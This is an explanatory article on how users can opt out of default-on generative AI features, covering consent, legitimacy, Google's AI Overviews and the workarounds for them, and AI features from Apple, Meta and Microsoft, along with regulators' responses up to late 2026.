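# Opting out of AI features: consent, trust and the legitimacy of rapid deployment

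## What it means to refuse an AI feature

Search engines, phones, word processors and messaging apps now include features built on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or sound on request. Companies usually add these features through updates to products that people chose for other reasons, and often turn them on by default. Some users welcome the features, while others try to get rid of them, which is commonly called "opting out". People disagree about how easy opting out should be, whether companies need their users' agreement in the first place, and how public support for AI changes when refusing is hard.

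For *Imposing AI* (2025), the design researchers Beignon, Thibault and Maudet spent four months from September 2024 collecting 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI elements in 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. They found AI buttons in the most prominent places on toolbars, AI features switched on by default, and decline buttons that said only "maybe later". The examples came from the researchers' own apps, their acquaintances and open calls on the social network Mastodon, so the collection shows which methods companies use but not how common each one is. The researchers also object to the spread of generative AI on environmental grounds, and they chose their examples with that concern in mind.

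An opt-in AI feature stays off until the user turns it on, while an opt-out, or default-on, feature runs until the user turns it off. A Firefox user drew this distinction in a support-forum post, *AI features seem to be opt-out instead of opt-in*, after an update turned AI features on and left the user to find the settings that block them. Bundling means supplying AI only together with a product people want for other reasons, sometimes at a higher price. Beignon and colleagues give the example of the office suite Microsoft 365, for which Microsoft raised the price of a personal subscription by 43 percent in January 2025. (European privacy lawyers use "bundling" more narrowly, for consent that a company folds into its general terms.) A workaround, such as a browser extension, lets the user avoid an AI feature without an off switch from its maker. Exit means refusing a feature by leaving the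 whole product.

### A scale of refusal

An email program might suddenly start showing a short AI-written summary above each long exchange of messages. Google has done roughly this with Gmail, where AI summaries were reaching free accounts around the world in 2026, according to the technology news site Android Authority. How much control users have over the summaries depends on what the company built.

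At the top of the scale, the program shows a notice explaining what the summaries do and which messages the software will read, and the summaries stay off until the user agrees. The wording of the question still matters a good deal. Microsoft's Recall, which saves snapshots of a person's activity on a Windows computer so they can search it later, stays off unless the owner accepts it during set-up. But Tom Morgan warns in *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide that the British consumer organisation Which? published in October 2026, that people can easily agree to it without realising what it does.

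One step down is the master switch, a single lasting setting that turns off all of a product's AI features, including later ones. AI summaries may appear without the user being asked, but changing the setting once removes them and also blocks the automatic replies added the next year. Mozilla announced such a control for Firefox in 2026. FlowingData's *Firefox will provide option to turn off AI features* (2026) quotes the company's promise of "a single place to block current and future generative AI features". If the setting didn't cover future features, users would have to refuse again after every update.

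Gmail users can refuse AI summaries only by giving up an older feature as well. Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview* says that hiding the summaries requires turning off a setting named "Smart features", and Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, notes that this also disables the spelling and grammar check. Google leaves the setting off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but users in the United States usually have to turn it off themselves.

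Many products have scattered settings instead. Our email user finds separate controls for summaries, suggested replies and help with drafting, and then finds the same three on the phone. Morgan describes this arrangement for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which someone with a personal account must untick separately in Word, Excel and PowerPoint on each device. Google's smart-feature settings also work independently of one another. Each of these controls may work as described, but the user has to find them all and keep track of new ones.

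If the maker provides no control, the user may find a workaround. The email user could install a browser extension that hides the summary box, or read the same mailbox through a different program. For web searches, Consumer Reports points readers to UDM14, a tool that opens a version of Google's results made up of ordinary links. Workarounds take some skill, and any update can break them because the maker never promised to support them. A workaround may also hide a feature without turning it off. The browser extension, for example, doesn't stop the company's computers from reading the messages and summarizing them.

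The email user can also close the account and move to another provider. For some services, leaving is the only option the company gives a user who disagrees with its terms. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) documents that the social network Bluesky tells such users they "must stop using" it, and Meta tells them not to access or use Facebook. Beignon and colleagues list obstacles to leaving. People may be unable to export their files in an open format, or their colleagues and friends may not want to move with them. Email is one of the easier products to leave because any provider can exchange messages with any other, but the user still has to give everybody a new address, and the new provider may add its own summaries a month later.

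Finally, some people cannot opt out. An employee cannot switch from an email program the employer picked without changing jobs, and Morgan notes that people who sign in with a work or school account may not see an option for Copilot.

The order of these steps is rough. Switching to a good free rival can be easier than searching through six menus, and a master switch is of little use if nobody can find it. The boundary in the middle of the scale, between refusing with the maker's help and refusing without it, is firmer. Makers help when they ask first or provide a master switch, or even several scattered ones, while people who rely on workarounds or exit have to manage on their own.

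### Four things a person might refuse

Two people who both say they want no AI in their email may have different complaints. Morgan mentions, in one sentence, AI features that take up room in familiar apps and AI features that handle people's information. Moving a button would satisfy the first complaint but not the second. This section separates four things a person might be refusing.

A person who refuses an AI feature may simply not want to see it. An email summary box, for example, takes up part of the screen and pushes the message down. When Google (2025) introduced summary cards in Gmail's mobile app, it promised that if a user often collapsed the cards, later ones would start out collapsed. The software would still have processed the message and generated the summary.

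Seeing an AI feature is different from using it, though the line can be hard to draw. Google's announcement distinguished cards that appear automatically from summaries that a user requests by pressing a button marked "summarize this email". Someone who sees the button but never presses it has not used the feature. It is less clear whether someone who glances at an automatic summary on the way to the message has used it. People can also open a feature by accident, as Beignon and colleagues found in Notion, a program for notes and documents, where pressing the space bar can open the AI assistant. Anyone counting users has to decide whether to include these cases.

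People may also refuse to have their data processed. The software must read a message to summarise it, and the company may also want to keep messages to train its models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, treats features and training separately in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). It observes that people may object to training on their work whether they like an AI feature or find it a nuisance. It is also firmer about training, saying that people "should always be able to opt out" of it, whereas it would "really be nice" if they could get rid of the features. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects complaints from social media, including one from a person who learned that an email feature came with permission to train language models on all their emails, and that the provider had enabled this by default. This person objected to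 the permission but may have wanted the feature itself.

Finally, a person might refuse to be affected by other people's use of AI. Someone who keeps AI summaries out of their own inbox may still write to colleagues whose email programs summarise every message they receive. In another complaint in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a person discovered that an organisation had been using AI all along to record their calls and pick out key words. No setting in that person's own account would have prevented this. The remedy in such cases, if there is one, is collective refusal, in which a school board, union, employer or legislature decides against an AI feature for a whole group.

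### Consent

Consent is informed and voluntary agreement, given with a real alternative and open to withdrawal. European data protection law gives the most detailed account of these conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, published *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) to explain each of these terms. The guidelines include examples that are more useful than the definition.

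The Board considers a photo-editing app that will not run unless users share their location and accept targeted advertising. Because photo editing requires neither, the Board concludes that users who agree have not done so freely. Another app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor without needing it, and works less well once the user withdraws permission. In the Board's view, this user never validly consented. The Board also doubts that employees can often refuse an employer freely. It rejects the argument that consent is free if users can get an equivalent service from a competitor. On that reasoning, a person's freedom would depend on what other firms sold, and a company would have to monitor its competitors to know whether its users' consent was still valid. If the Board is right, users who could leave a service do not consent simply by continuing to use it.

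These rules have two limits when applied to AI features. The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, so it doesn't cover a user's dislike of how a button looks. Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for processing data, and a company that relies on another ground may lawfully turn on AI summaries by default without consent. The Board's conditions therefore serve here as a careful standard for judging whether users agreed, and a maker that falls short of them has not necessarily broken the law.

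Research on the design of social platforms offers a more demanding account of consent. *Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) starts from affirmative consent, which feminist campaigners developed against sexual assault. Under it, silence does not count as agreement and "no" is the default. Im and colleagues argue that consent should be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a paper on voice assistants, matches each of these properties to a passage of the GDPR, so the feminist and legal accounts largely agree. The "unburdensome" requirement is especially useful for AI features, because scattered settings make refusal burdensome. Other parts of the account fit less well. Im and colleagues require enthusiasm, which is a lot to expect of someone deciding whether to use email summaries, and they wrote mainly about how people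 treat one another online. They also concede that software that constantly asked for consent would place an extraordinary burden on its users.

The requirement that people be informed is harder to meet than it looks. EFF's *Privacy considerations with AI tools* starts by having readers find out whether they are already using AI, and people can hardly have agreed to a feature they don't know exists. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* takes its model for withdrawing consent from research ethics, where participants in nearly all studies may do so at any time. Defenders of default-on features usually rely on tacit consent, a weaker form that an observer infers from what people do, such as continuing to use a product. The strength of that inference depends partly on the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option is preset.

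### Legitimacy

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an article in political philosophy, distinguishes two senses of legitimacy, one concerning why people put up with others' power over them and the other whether they should. So users might put up with a product change that the company had no right to make, and a company might have the right to change its product without anyone's consent.

Legitimacy in the sociological sense means being accepted as having the right to impose something, while in the normative sense it means actually having that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the classic account of the sociological sense is that of the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its members believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in the law. The political theorist David Beetham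 takes a position between the two. He holds that power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it, and that their simply believing it is legitimate is not enough.

Philosophers developed these ideas for states. An email provider cannot imprison anybody, and most of its users can leave. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, Azizzadeh and Au, 2025), a paper on how companies cut carbon emissions, gives a reason to extend the ideas to companies anyway. It argues that companies exert power whenever they act voluntarily with predictable and significant effects on others. A company that rearranges millions of inboxes overnight seems to meet that description, though its power is mild, and milder still where leaving is easy. The paper also distinguishes perceived from actual legitimacy, and compares the difference to speeding, which is illegal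 whether or not the police catch the driver. Surveys and complaints about an AI feature are therefore good evidence of whether people accept the change, but cannot settle by themselves whether the company was entitled to make it.

Normative legitimacy does not have to rest on consent either. John Locke thought that rulers needed the consent of the ruled, express or tacit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even for Locke consent was not enough. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A maker could defend default-on summaries in a similar way, by arguing that most users are better off with them than with whatever they would have chosen in a settings menu.

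### Political durability

Political durability is whether the spread of AI survives elections, laws and organised opposition. The idea comes from the study of public policy. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik (2008) examined why some celebrated reforms last while others come undone after legislators pass them. Luetjens, in *On the Durability of Policy Reforms*, defines durability as a reform's capacity to keep its "stability, coherence, and integrity" over time while pursuing its original aims, and separates superficial adjustments from changes to a reform's core. By that distinction, a law that forced email providers to add an off switch for AI summaries would be an adjustment to the spread of AI, while a law that banned the summaries would reverse part of it.

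In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) urge analysts to ask in advance whether a policy is more likely to build a constituency that defends it or to create resentment that later undermines it. Their case was the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Nobody voted for default-on AI, so its makers have no statute to protect them. Users who come to depend on AI summaries might still defend them, and users who could not get rid of them might support a politician who promises to help.

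The ability to refuse an AI feature could matter for consent, for trust in the feature and its maker, and for whether the adoption of AI lasts, or for only some of these. Users may trust a company more for providing a switch that they never use, and a feature that nobody agreed to may remain in place after every election. The three questions therefore need separate answers.

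## How Google Search came to show AI answers by default

Google first offered AI-written answers in Search only to people who signed up for them. A year later it began showing them to everyone in the United States, and by late 2026 it still had no lasting setting to turn them off. Google announced most of these steps on its own blog, so the dates are fairly firm even where news reports differ.

### From experiment to default

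In May 2023, at its annual developer conference, Google I/O, Google announced the Search Generative Experience, which placed a short AI-written summary above the ordinary results, with links and suggested follow-up questions. According to Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI*, the experiment covered only searches in English in the United States, and people had to sign up through Search Labs, a programme for trying early experiments. Google opened access on 25 May. That day, in *3 new ways generative AI can help you search*, Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary (2023) told people on the waiting list to expect an email and invited others to tap the Labs icon to join.

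Google dropped the sign-up in two steps. According to Search Engine Land, a trade news site, Google began testing the summaries in March 2024 on some users who had not signed up. On 14 May 2024, Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of search, announced that the summaries, now named AI Overviews, would start rolling out to everyone in the United States. Reid (2024) wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that she expected them to reach hundreds of millions of people that week and more than a billion by the end of the year.

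Reid supported the decision with results from the trial in Search Labs, where people had used the summaries billions of times. Google had found that people with the summaries searched more and were more satisfied. But Labs users had asked to try the feature, so their enthusiasm was weak evidence of how everyone else would react. Within weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. Google replied that many were fake, but in *AI Overviews* it also admitted that some "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" summaries had appeared, mostly for unusual searches. Its example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which hardly anyone had asked before the screenshots spread.

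On launch day, 9to5Google (2024), a news site that covers the company, reported that users could not simply turn AI Overviews off. Google instead added a "Web" filter that shows only links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* reproduces an FAQ in which Google explained that some people want web links for some searches. The switch in Search Labs remained, but Google warned on a help page from June 2024 that turning off the Labs experiment "will not disable all AI Overviews". The volunteers of 2023 therefore had more control over AI answers than the general public did a year later.

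AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style way of searching, spent less than three months as an experiment before its general release, compared with a year for AI Overviews. It splits a question into subtopics, runs many searches at once and writes a single answer, and the user can then ask follow-up questions. Google introduced it in March 2025 as an opt-in Labs experiment, starting with people who paid for its AI subscription. The same announcement, *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, extended AI Overviews to teenagers and to people who had not signed in. On 20 May 2025 (9to5Google, 2025), AI Mode began rolling out across the United States with "no Labs sign-up required" (Google, *AI in Search*).

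AI Mode at least had its own tab, so people had to choose it, but Google then started to connect it to the default results page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Tests Blending AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2025) describes a test, announced on 1 December 2025, in which phone users could enter AI Mode by asking a follow-up question to an AI Overview. At Google I/O on 19 May 2026, Google made this available worldwide on phones and computers.

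Google also introduced a new search box at the 2026 conference. Michigan Public (2026), a public radio station, described the old one as an austere single line that had been the world's most popular way into the web for about 25 years. The new box expands to fit long questions, accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs, and uses AI to suggest wording. Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026) reported that Google would also add agents, programs that track a topic or make reservations for the user, and that some features would at first be limited to paying subscribers.

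After the redesign, an ordinary search still produced links, with an AI Overview wherever Google's systems determined that one would be especially helpful. AI Mode did not become the default, although PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quotes a search specialist named Haynes who had seen colleagues worry that it would and who thought Google was getting close. Some coverage overstated the change. A headline on the technology site The Next Web said that Google had "killed the blue links", but Google promised in *A new era for AI Search* that people would continue to get "a range of results".

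By June 2026, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion, by Google's count. Some countries got AI Overviews late. L'Internaute's *AI Overviews* (2026) dates their arrival in France to 22 July 2026.

### What searchers could turn off by December 2026

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes AI Overviews as "a core Google Search feature, like knowledge panels" (the boxes of facts that appear beside some results) and states that users cannot turn such features off. This had not changed by 8 November, when Tangermann (2026) complained about it in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, during Google's dispute with schools over AI.

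On 30 November 2026, Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a different control, which lets people keep a record of their activity in Search, Maps and Shopping without letting Google train AI on it. Bot Mutiny's *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that a policy from earlier in the year had forced users to choose between allowing training and giving up their search history.

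The setting only partly addresses one objection to AI features, which is about people's data. It applies to future activity, and according to McNeal (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*, it will take some months to reach users worldwide. People who use it will see as many AI Overviews as before.

### How the workarounds work, and where they fail

People who do not want to see AI Overviews have four main ways to avoid them. Google recommends only the Web filter, which it offers as another way to view results rather than a way to turn AI Overviews off. After running a search, the user selects "Web" below the search box, sometimes inside a menu called "More", and gets a page of text links. The user has to do this again for each search, and the AI Overview may already have appeared by then.

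Chrome users can make the filter permanent with some effort. In *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, Corbett (2026) explains how to create a custom search engine in Chrome's settings and make it the default. Its address ends in the code "udm=14", which makes Google open the Web results directly. (The UDM14 tool mentioned earlier uses the same code.) Corbett notes that the Web page leaves out top news stories and Wikipedia summaries. After the change, the browser's search suggestions were also much more limited, and the search bar no longer worked as a calculator. The change affects only searches typed into Chrome's own bar, so searches from Google's home page still show AI Overviews.

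Adding "-ai" to a search is simpler. A hyphen directly before a word tells Google to leave out results containing that word, and here it also happens to remove the AI Overview. Corbett found this reliable, but the user must remember to type it every time. It also works poorly for searches about AI, because it excludes the pages the user wants.

Browser extensions can hide AI Overviews without any extra typing. CivAI's *How to*, a short guide to avoiding AI Overviews, counts about a dozen in the extension directories and recommends "Hide Google AI Overviews", partly because its code is public. An extension has to recognise the summary in the page's layout to hide it, and it does not work in Google's phone app. Users also have to trust the developer, because an extension that can edit a search page can also read it.

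The last method is to use another search engine, which is a form of exit, though a fairly easy one. CivAI suggests Kagi, which charges a subscription and makes its AI tools opt-in, and DuckDuckGo, a free search engine that competes with Google on privacy. Like Google, DuckDuckGo shows AI summaries for some searches by default, but users can choose to see them less often or turn them off in the settings. It also runs a separate page where, it says, AI-generated images are filtered out by default and "all other AI features have been removed completely".

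In *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results*, Bonggolto (2026) reports on a screenshot in which a Google AI Overview recommended DuckDuckGo's AI-free page, apparently in response to searches such as "no AI". DuckDuckGo itself had posted the screenshot.

### Did people leave?

Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs* (2026) gives the main growth figures that DuckDuckGo published soon after Google's redesign. From 20 to 25 May 2026, installs of its app in the United States were on average 18.1 percent higher than a week earlier, with a peak of 30.5 percent on 25 May. On iPhones, the average rise was 33 percent and the peak was 69.9 percent. Visits to DuckDuckGo's AI-free page rose by an average of 22.7 percent. The baseline is short, as the comparison is with the previous six days, according to CyberInsider (2026).

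The timing fits DuckDuckGo's explanation that people were reacting to Google. The company also said its growth in the United States was several times its growth abroad, which it attributed to the announcement being centred on the United States. But Engadget noted that Google was rolling out the new search box wherever AI Mode was available. American news coverage might explain the difference just as well. Google had also recently faced criticism for installing a four-gigabyte AI model with its Chrome browser without asking, which The Next Web's *DuckDuckGo installs jumped 18% after Google killed the blue links* (2026) suggests sped up the departures.

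The rise was small compared with Google's size. DuckDuckGo has roughly 3 percent of the American search market, according to The Next Web. If all of its search traffic had grown by 18 percent, that share would have reached only about 3.5 percent. The real effect must have been much smaller, because installs count one week's new users, not searches by existing users. Some new users may have kept Google for most of their searches or deleted the app within days.

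DuckDuckGo also had an interest in the story because it gains when people leave Google. It chose which figures to release, and it published percentages without counts. Its chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, told reporters that Google was "force-feeding AI with no way to opt out". Google did lack an off switch, but he left out the Web filter. The figures for DuckDuckGo's AI-free page are better evidence of what people wanted than the figures for app installs, because the ordinary app shows AI summaries until the user changes a setting.

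Visits to that page kept growing for at least a few more days. MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026) reported that traffic reached three times its earlier level on 28 May and had averaged about 84 percent above the baseline since 19 May. The average for the first six days was only 22.7 percent above the baseline, so if DuckDuckGo used similar baselines for both sets of figures, most of the growth came after 25 May. TechCrunch published the first install figures on 26 May, so news coverage may have drawn some of the later visitors.

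It is unclear whether the rise lasted. DuckDuckGo does not appear to have released comparable figures for June or later, and Bonggolto was still quoting the May numbers on 19 June. The public evidence covers about ten days. It shows that some people were annoyed enough to try an alternative, but not how many of them changed their habits.

### An off switch for websites

In 2026, Google built an off switch for its AI search features, but for website owners rather than searchers. To write an AI Overview, Google's software finds relevant web pages and draws its answer from them, a step called grounding. Unlike searchers, publishers worry that people who get the answer on Google will not visit the sites that supplied it. Google's existing controls did not address this well. Publishers could refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on their pages, and they could limit the excerpts Google showed.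 But according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, the limits on excerpts were designed for ordinary results and simply applied to AI Overviews too.

The pressure to change this came largely from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator. A 2024 law lets the CMA set binding rules for a company that it has designated as having "strategic market status", meaning that its power in some digital market is large and likely to last, and that its position there is strategically important. The designation does not imply that the company has broken competition law. The CMA designated Google for general search on 10 October 2025, and on 28 January 2026 it proposed that publishers be able to keep their pages out of Google's AI features.

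On the day of the proposal, Google said it was exploring such an opt-out and warned that new controls must avoid "breaking Search" by making it fragmented or confusing. In March it told the CMA that it was developing one. On 3 June the CMA made the requirement binding, and Google began testing the control with some British site owners, promising to extend it worldwide later. Google credits feedback from publishers as well as its talks with regulators, but the timing suggests that the CMA's proposal prompted it to act on what had been a general complaint.

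The control is a setting in Search Console, the tool that site owners use to manage how Google displays their pages. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that a site that opts out will not appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode, and that Google will not use its pages to ground their answers. Google promises that opting out will not affect the site's ranking in ordinary results, but the site gives up any visitors the AI features would have sent. Google also started showing owners how often their pages appear in AI answers, and Android Authority's *Google will let websites opt out of AI Overviews* suggests that these statistics may be partly meant to tempt owners to stay in.

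The CMA's rules go further than the first version of this setting. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold individual pages or sections of a site, and refuse the use of their content for training as well as grounding. Google must also credit its sources clearly. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* forbids Google from penalising publishers that opt out, for example by ranking their pages lower. Google has nine months from 3 June, until early March 2027, to comply in full. Southern (2026) reported in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that the control was already rolling out by 1 August 2026.

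Several publishers asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode but did not get them. They felt they had to appear in AI Overviews because these are so prominent on the page, but they did not want to supply AI Mode as well. The CMA was not convinced that the rules needed this much detail.

One legal ground for the requirement is that it stops Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its generative AI services alongside its traditional search engine. Searchers could make nearly the same objection to AI Overviews, since they too must take the AI with the search engine. The CMA's rules do not give searchers a matching right, but the CMA expects them to benefit indirectly through better web content, clearer sources and more competition among AI services.

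Other British measures affect searchers more directly but do not let them turn off AI answers. According to PPC Land (2026), the January proposals included screens on Android phones and in Chrome that would ask people to choose a search engine. These would make it easier to leave Google but would not change Google itself. On 17 June the CMA added rules on fair ranking, which cover AI Overviews, and on users' ability to move their data. Even if a British reader's favourite newspapers all opt out of Google's AI features, that reader will still see AI Overviews, drawn from the sites that did not opt out.

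## AI switched on in phones, messaging apps and office software

People who dislike AI Overviews can easily switch to another search engine. Replacing a phone, a messaging app that all their friends use, or the office program their employer chose is much harder, so users of these products depend more on the controls the maker provides. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft all added generative AI to such products between 2024 and 2026. Some asked users first, and at least one offers no off switch.

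### Phones

Apple Intelligence is a group of AI features that summarise messages and notifications, edit writing and create images on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. When Apple released the first of them in October 2024, owners had to turn them on. In January 2025, Apple turned them on by default with version 18.3 of the iPhone's software, and owners of compatible phones who did not want them had to turn them off in the settings. The next month, some owners complained that a small update had turned the features back on.

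Turning off all the iPhone's AI features is easy once the owner finds the setting. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools* explains that a single toggle does this and can also free a lot of storage. Turning off only some of the features is more awkward. Notification summaries have their own switch, but to turn off only the writing tools, an owner has to set a content restriction in Screen Time, a menu meant for limiting how people use the phone. The single toggle was still in place in August 2026, when Mitra (2026) recommended it to iPhone owners in *10 Ways To Steer Clear Of AI With Your New Mobile Phone*.

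Apple's worst trouble came from its summaries of news alerts, which condensed several notifications from one app into a single line under that app's logo. In December 2024 the BBC complained that one summary made it appear to have reported, falsely, that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. Another summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final had been played. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, in the same update that turned Apple Intelligence on by default. It brought them back that September as an option, with a warning that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

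In this case the pressure came largely from publishers, whose names appeared above sentences they had not written. Letting readers turn the summaries off would not have helped the BBC much, because everyone who left them on would still have seen the false report.

Google is replacing Google Assistant on Android phones with Gemini, its generative AI chatbot. Assistant, which dates from 2016, carries out voice commands such as setting a timer. In March 2025 Google announced that it would move Assistant users on phones to Gemini and then withdraw Assistant from most phones. In December it postponed the end of that process into 2026. According to Mitra, Android owners could still switch back to Assistant in August 2026, usually through the phone's app settings, or through the Google app on some Samsung and Xiaomi phones. They can refuse Gemini this way only while Google keeps Assistant running.

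Google also confused many Android users in mid-2025 when it emailed them that Gemini would soon be able to help with calls, text messages and WhatsApp, whether or not they had turned off "Gemini Apps Activity". That setting controls whether Google keeps users' conversations with Gemini, but people had assumed that it also limited what Gemini could do. Some thought Google was overriding their refusal. Google replied that users could still disconnect Gemini from each app.

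Samsung adds its own AI features, called Galaxy AI, to its Android phones. Each tool has a separate switch, but Consumer Reports found the most important ones on a single page and judged them the easiest to turn off of all the products in its guide.

### The Meta AI button in WhatsApp

Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in the United States and several other countries in spring 2024. By the end of May, Ortutay's *Meta AI can answer search queries and recommend a cocktail bar* (2024) reported that users could not really turn it off. WhatsApp users in the European Union, Britain and Australia got the assistant about a year later, as a blue circle in the corner of the chat list. Users there depend on WhatsApp more than on rivals such as Apple's iMessage, and many complained on Reddit, according to TechRadar's *WhatsApp says forcing blue Meta AI circle on everyone*.

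WhatsApp replied that the feature was "entirely optional", the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* reported. WhatsApp meant that users do not have to use Meta AI, but they cannot remove the button, and many of the complaints were about having to see it.

In April 2025 WhatsApp also introduced a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. It leaves the Meta AI circle in place, but heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* explains that it stops everyone in a conversation from calling up Meta AI there. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that only the participants can read them. If a friend types "@Meta AI" and a question into a shared chat, that part of the conversation loses this protection and Meta may use it for training, according to EFF, though the rest of the chat stays encrypted. Few other controls let one person limit other people's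 use of AI in a shared conversation, but this one is off by default and users must turn it on for each chat.

Meta also has a commercial reason to want people to talk to its assistant. PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion* reported that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use conversations with its AI to target advertising. It would not use conversations on WhatsApp unless the user had linked WhatsApp to Meta's shared account system.

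In July 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused a dominant position by installing Meta AI in WhatsApp without any request from users and placing it prominently on the screen. The authority suggested that Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on users, which is close to the users' own complaint, but its legal concern was mainly with competitors. Meta could steer WhatsApp's very large user base to its own assistant without having to win people over, and users might come to depend on it as its answers grew more useful to them.

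In October 2025 Meta gave the regulators a simpler case by changing its terms for businesses to ban rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. On 24 December the Italian Competition Authority announced that Meta had to suspend those terms while the investigation continued (*Meta AI*, 2025). The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own case the same month. In March 2026 Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent in practice to the ban.

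On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It was the Commission's second interim order under its current competition rules. Meta said it would appeal (Stan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*, 2026). The order can last up to three years, according to its full text (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

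These orders do not help people who want no assistant. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said that Europeans would be able to choose which assistants to use with WhatsApp "without that decision being made for them", but that choice does not include removing Meta's. The Italian investigation into the original installation is due to end on 31 December 2026, so the regulator could still address the button itself.

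### Recall and Copilot in Windows

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a main feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with chips for running AI. Recall would take snapshots of the screen every few seconds. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default and stressed that the data stayed on the computer. Security researchers soon showed that anyone who got into the owner's account, including malicious software, could read Recall's record of what the owner had seen. The British data protection regulator asked Microsoft about its safeguards.

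Microsoft backed down before Recall reached the public. On 7 June it promised to leave Recall off unless the owner turned it on, to encrypt the records and to require a face scan, fingerprint or PIN to open them. A week later it withdrew Recall from the launch for more testing. It released Recall generally in April 2025. The BBC's description of Recall as an "always-on tool" that Microsoft later allowed people to disable is a little misleading, because ordinary customers never received an always-on version.

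Recall was still opt-in in October 2026. Morgan explains that owners who turn it on can later stop the snapshots and delete the saved ones from the same menu. Recall can still affect people who never turned it on, because a friend's computer may save images of the messages they send. The messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its window on Windows by default in May 2025 to prevent this.

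Microsoft took longer to reconsider Copilot, which it had added to the Windows taskbar and then to small programs such as Notepad. In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote that the system was evolving to let AI agents carry out tasks for users, and he received many hostile replies. In March 2026 he announced that Microsoft would remove some of the Copilot buttons from Windows, starting with Notepad, Photos and the screenshot tool. Microsoft did not give users one setting to turn off all AI in Windows.

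Judging by published advice, removing the Copilot app has become simpler. Consumer Reports, in an undated guide, told owners of Windows 11 Pro and of Copilot+ PCs that they would have to edit the system's configuration, which it thought most people would not want to try. Morgan tells Windows 11 owners to uninstall Copilot from the ordinary list of apps. Neither method removes the Copilot buttons in Word and Excel, because they belong to a different product.

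### Edge and Bing

Microsoft made similar concessions in its browser, Edge, and its search engine, Bing. In June 2026 it dropped an Edge feature that used AI to search a person's browsing history, after a backlash (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft just pulled the plug on Edge’s creepy AI history search*). The same month Jordi Ribas, who leads search at Microsoft, introduced a browser extension that removes Copilot's answers from Bing's results. Ribas said "Not everyone wants AI for everything" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search*). Windows Central's *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search* reports that Microsoft has released further tools for turning off AI on Bing.

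The Bing extension resembles the ones that hide Google's AI Overviews, but Microsoft makes it for its own search engine. It shows that a company can separate AI answers from ordinary results when it wants to. Microsoft took less of a risk than Google would, though, because Bing has far fewer users and Microsoft could hope to attract people who were annoyed with Google.

In October 2026 Microsoft was testing a new switch in Edge Canary, an early test version of the browser. The switch disables "on-device" AI features, which run on the user's computer instead of Microsoft's servers. Vivek (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI* that it was not yet clear exactly what the switch turned off. A tutorial on the Windows 11 Forum, *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge*, describes a setting that controls whether Edge saves AI models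 on the computer. Such a setting would save storage and might satisfy people who object to a browser downloading large files, but it would not by itself stop features that send a page or a question to Microsoft's servers. Firefox's master switch, by comparison, covers all the browser's generative AI features.

### Paying for Copilot in Microsoft 365

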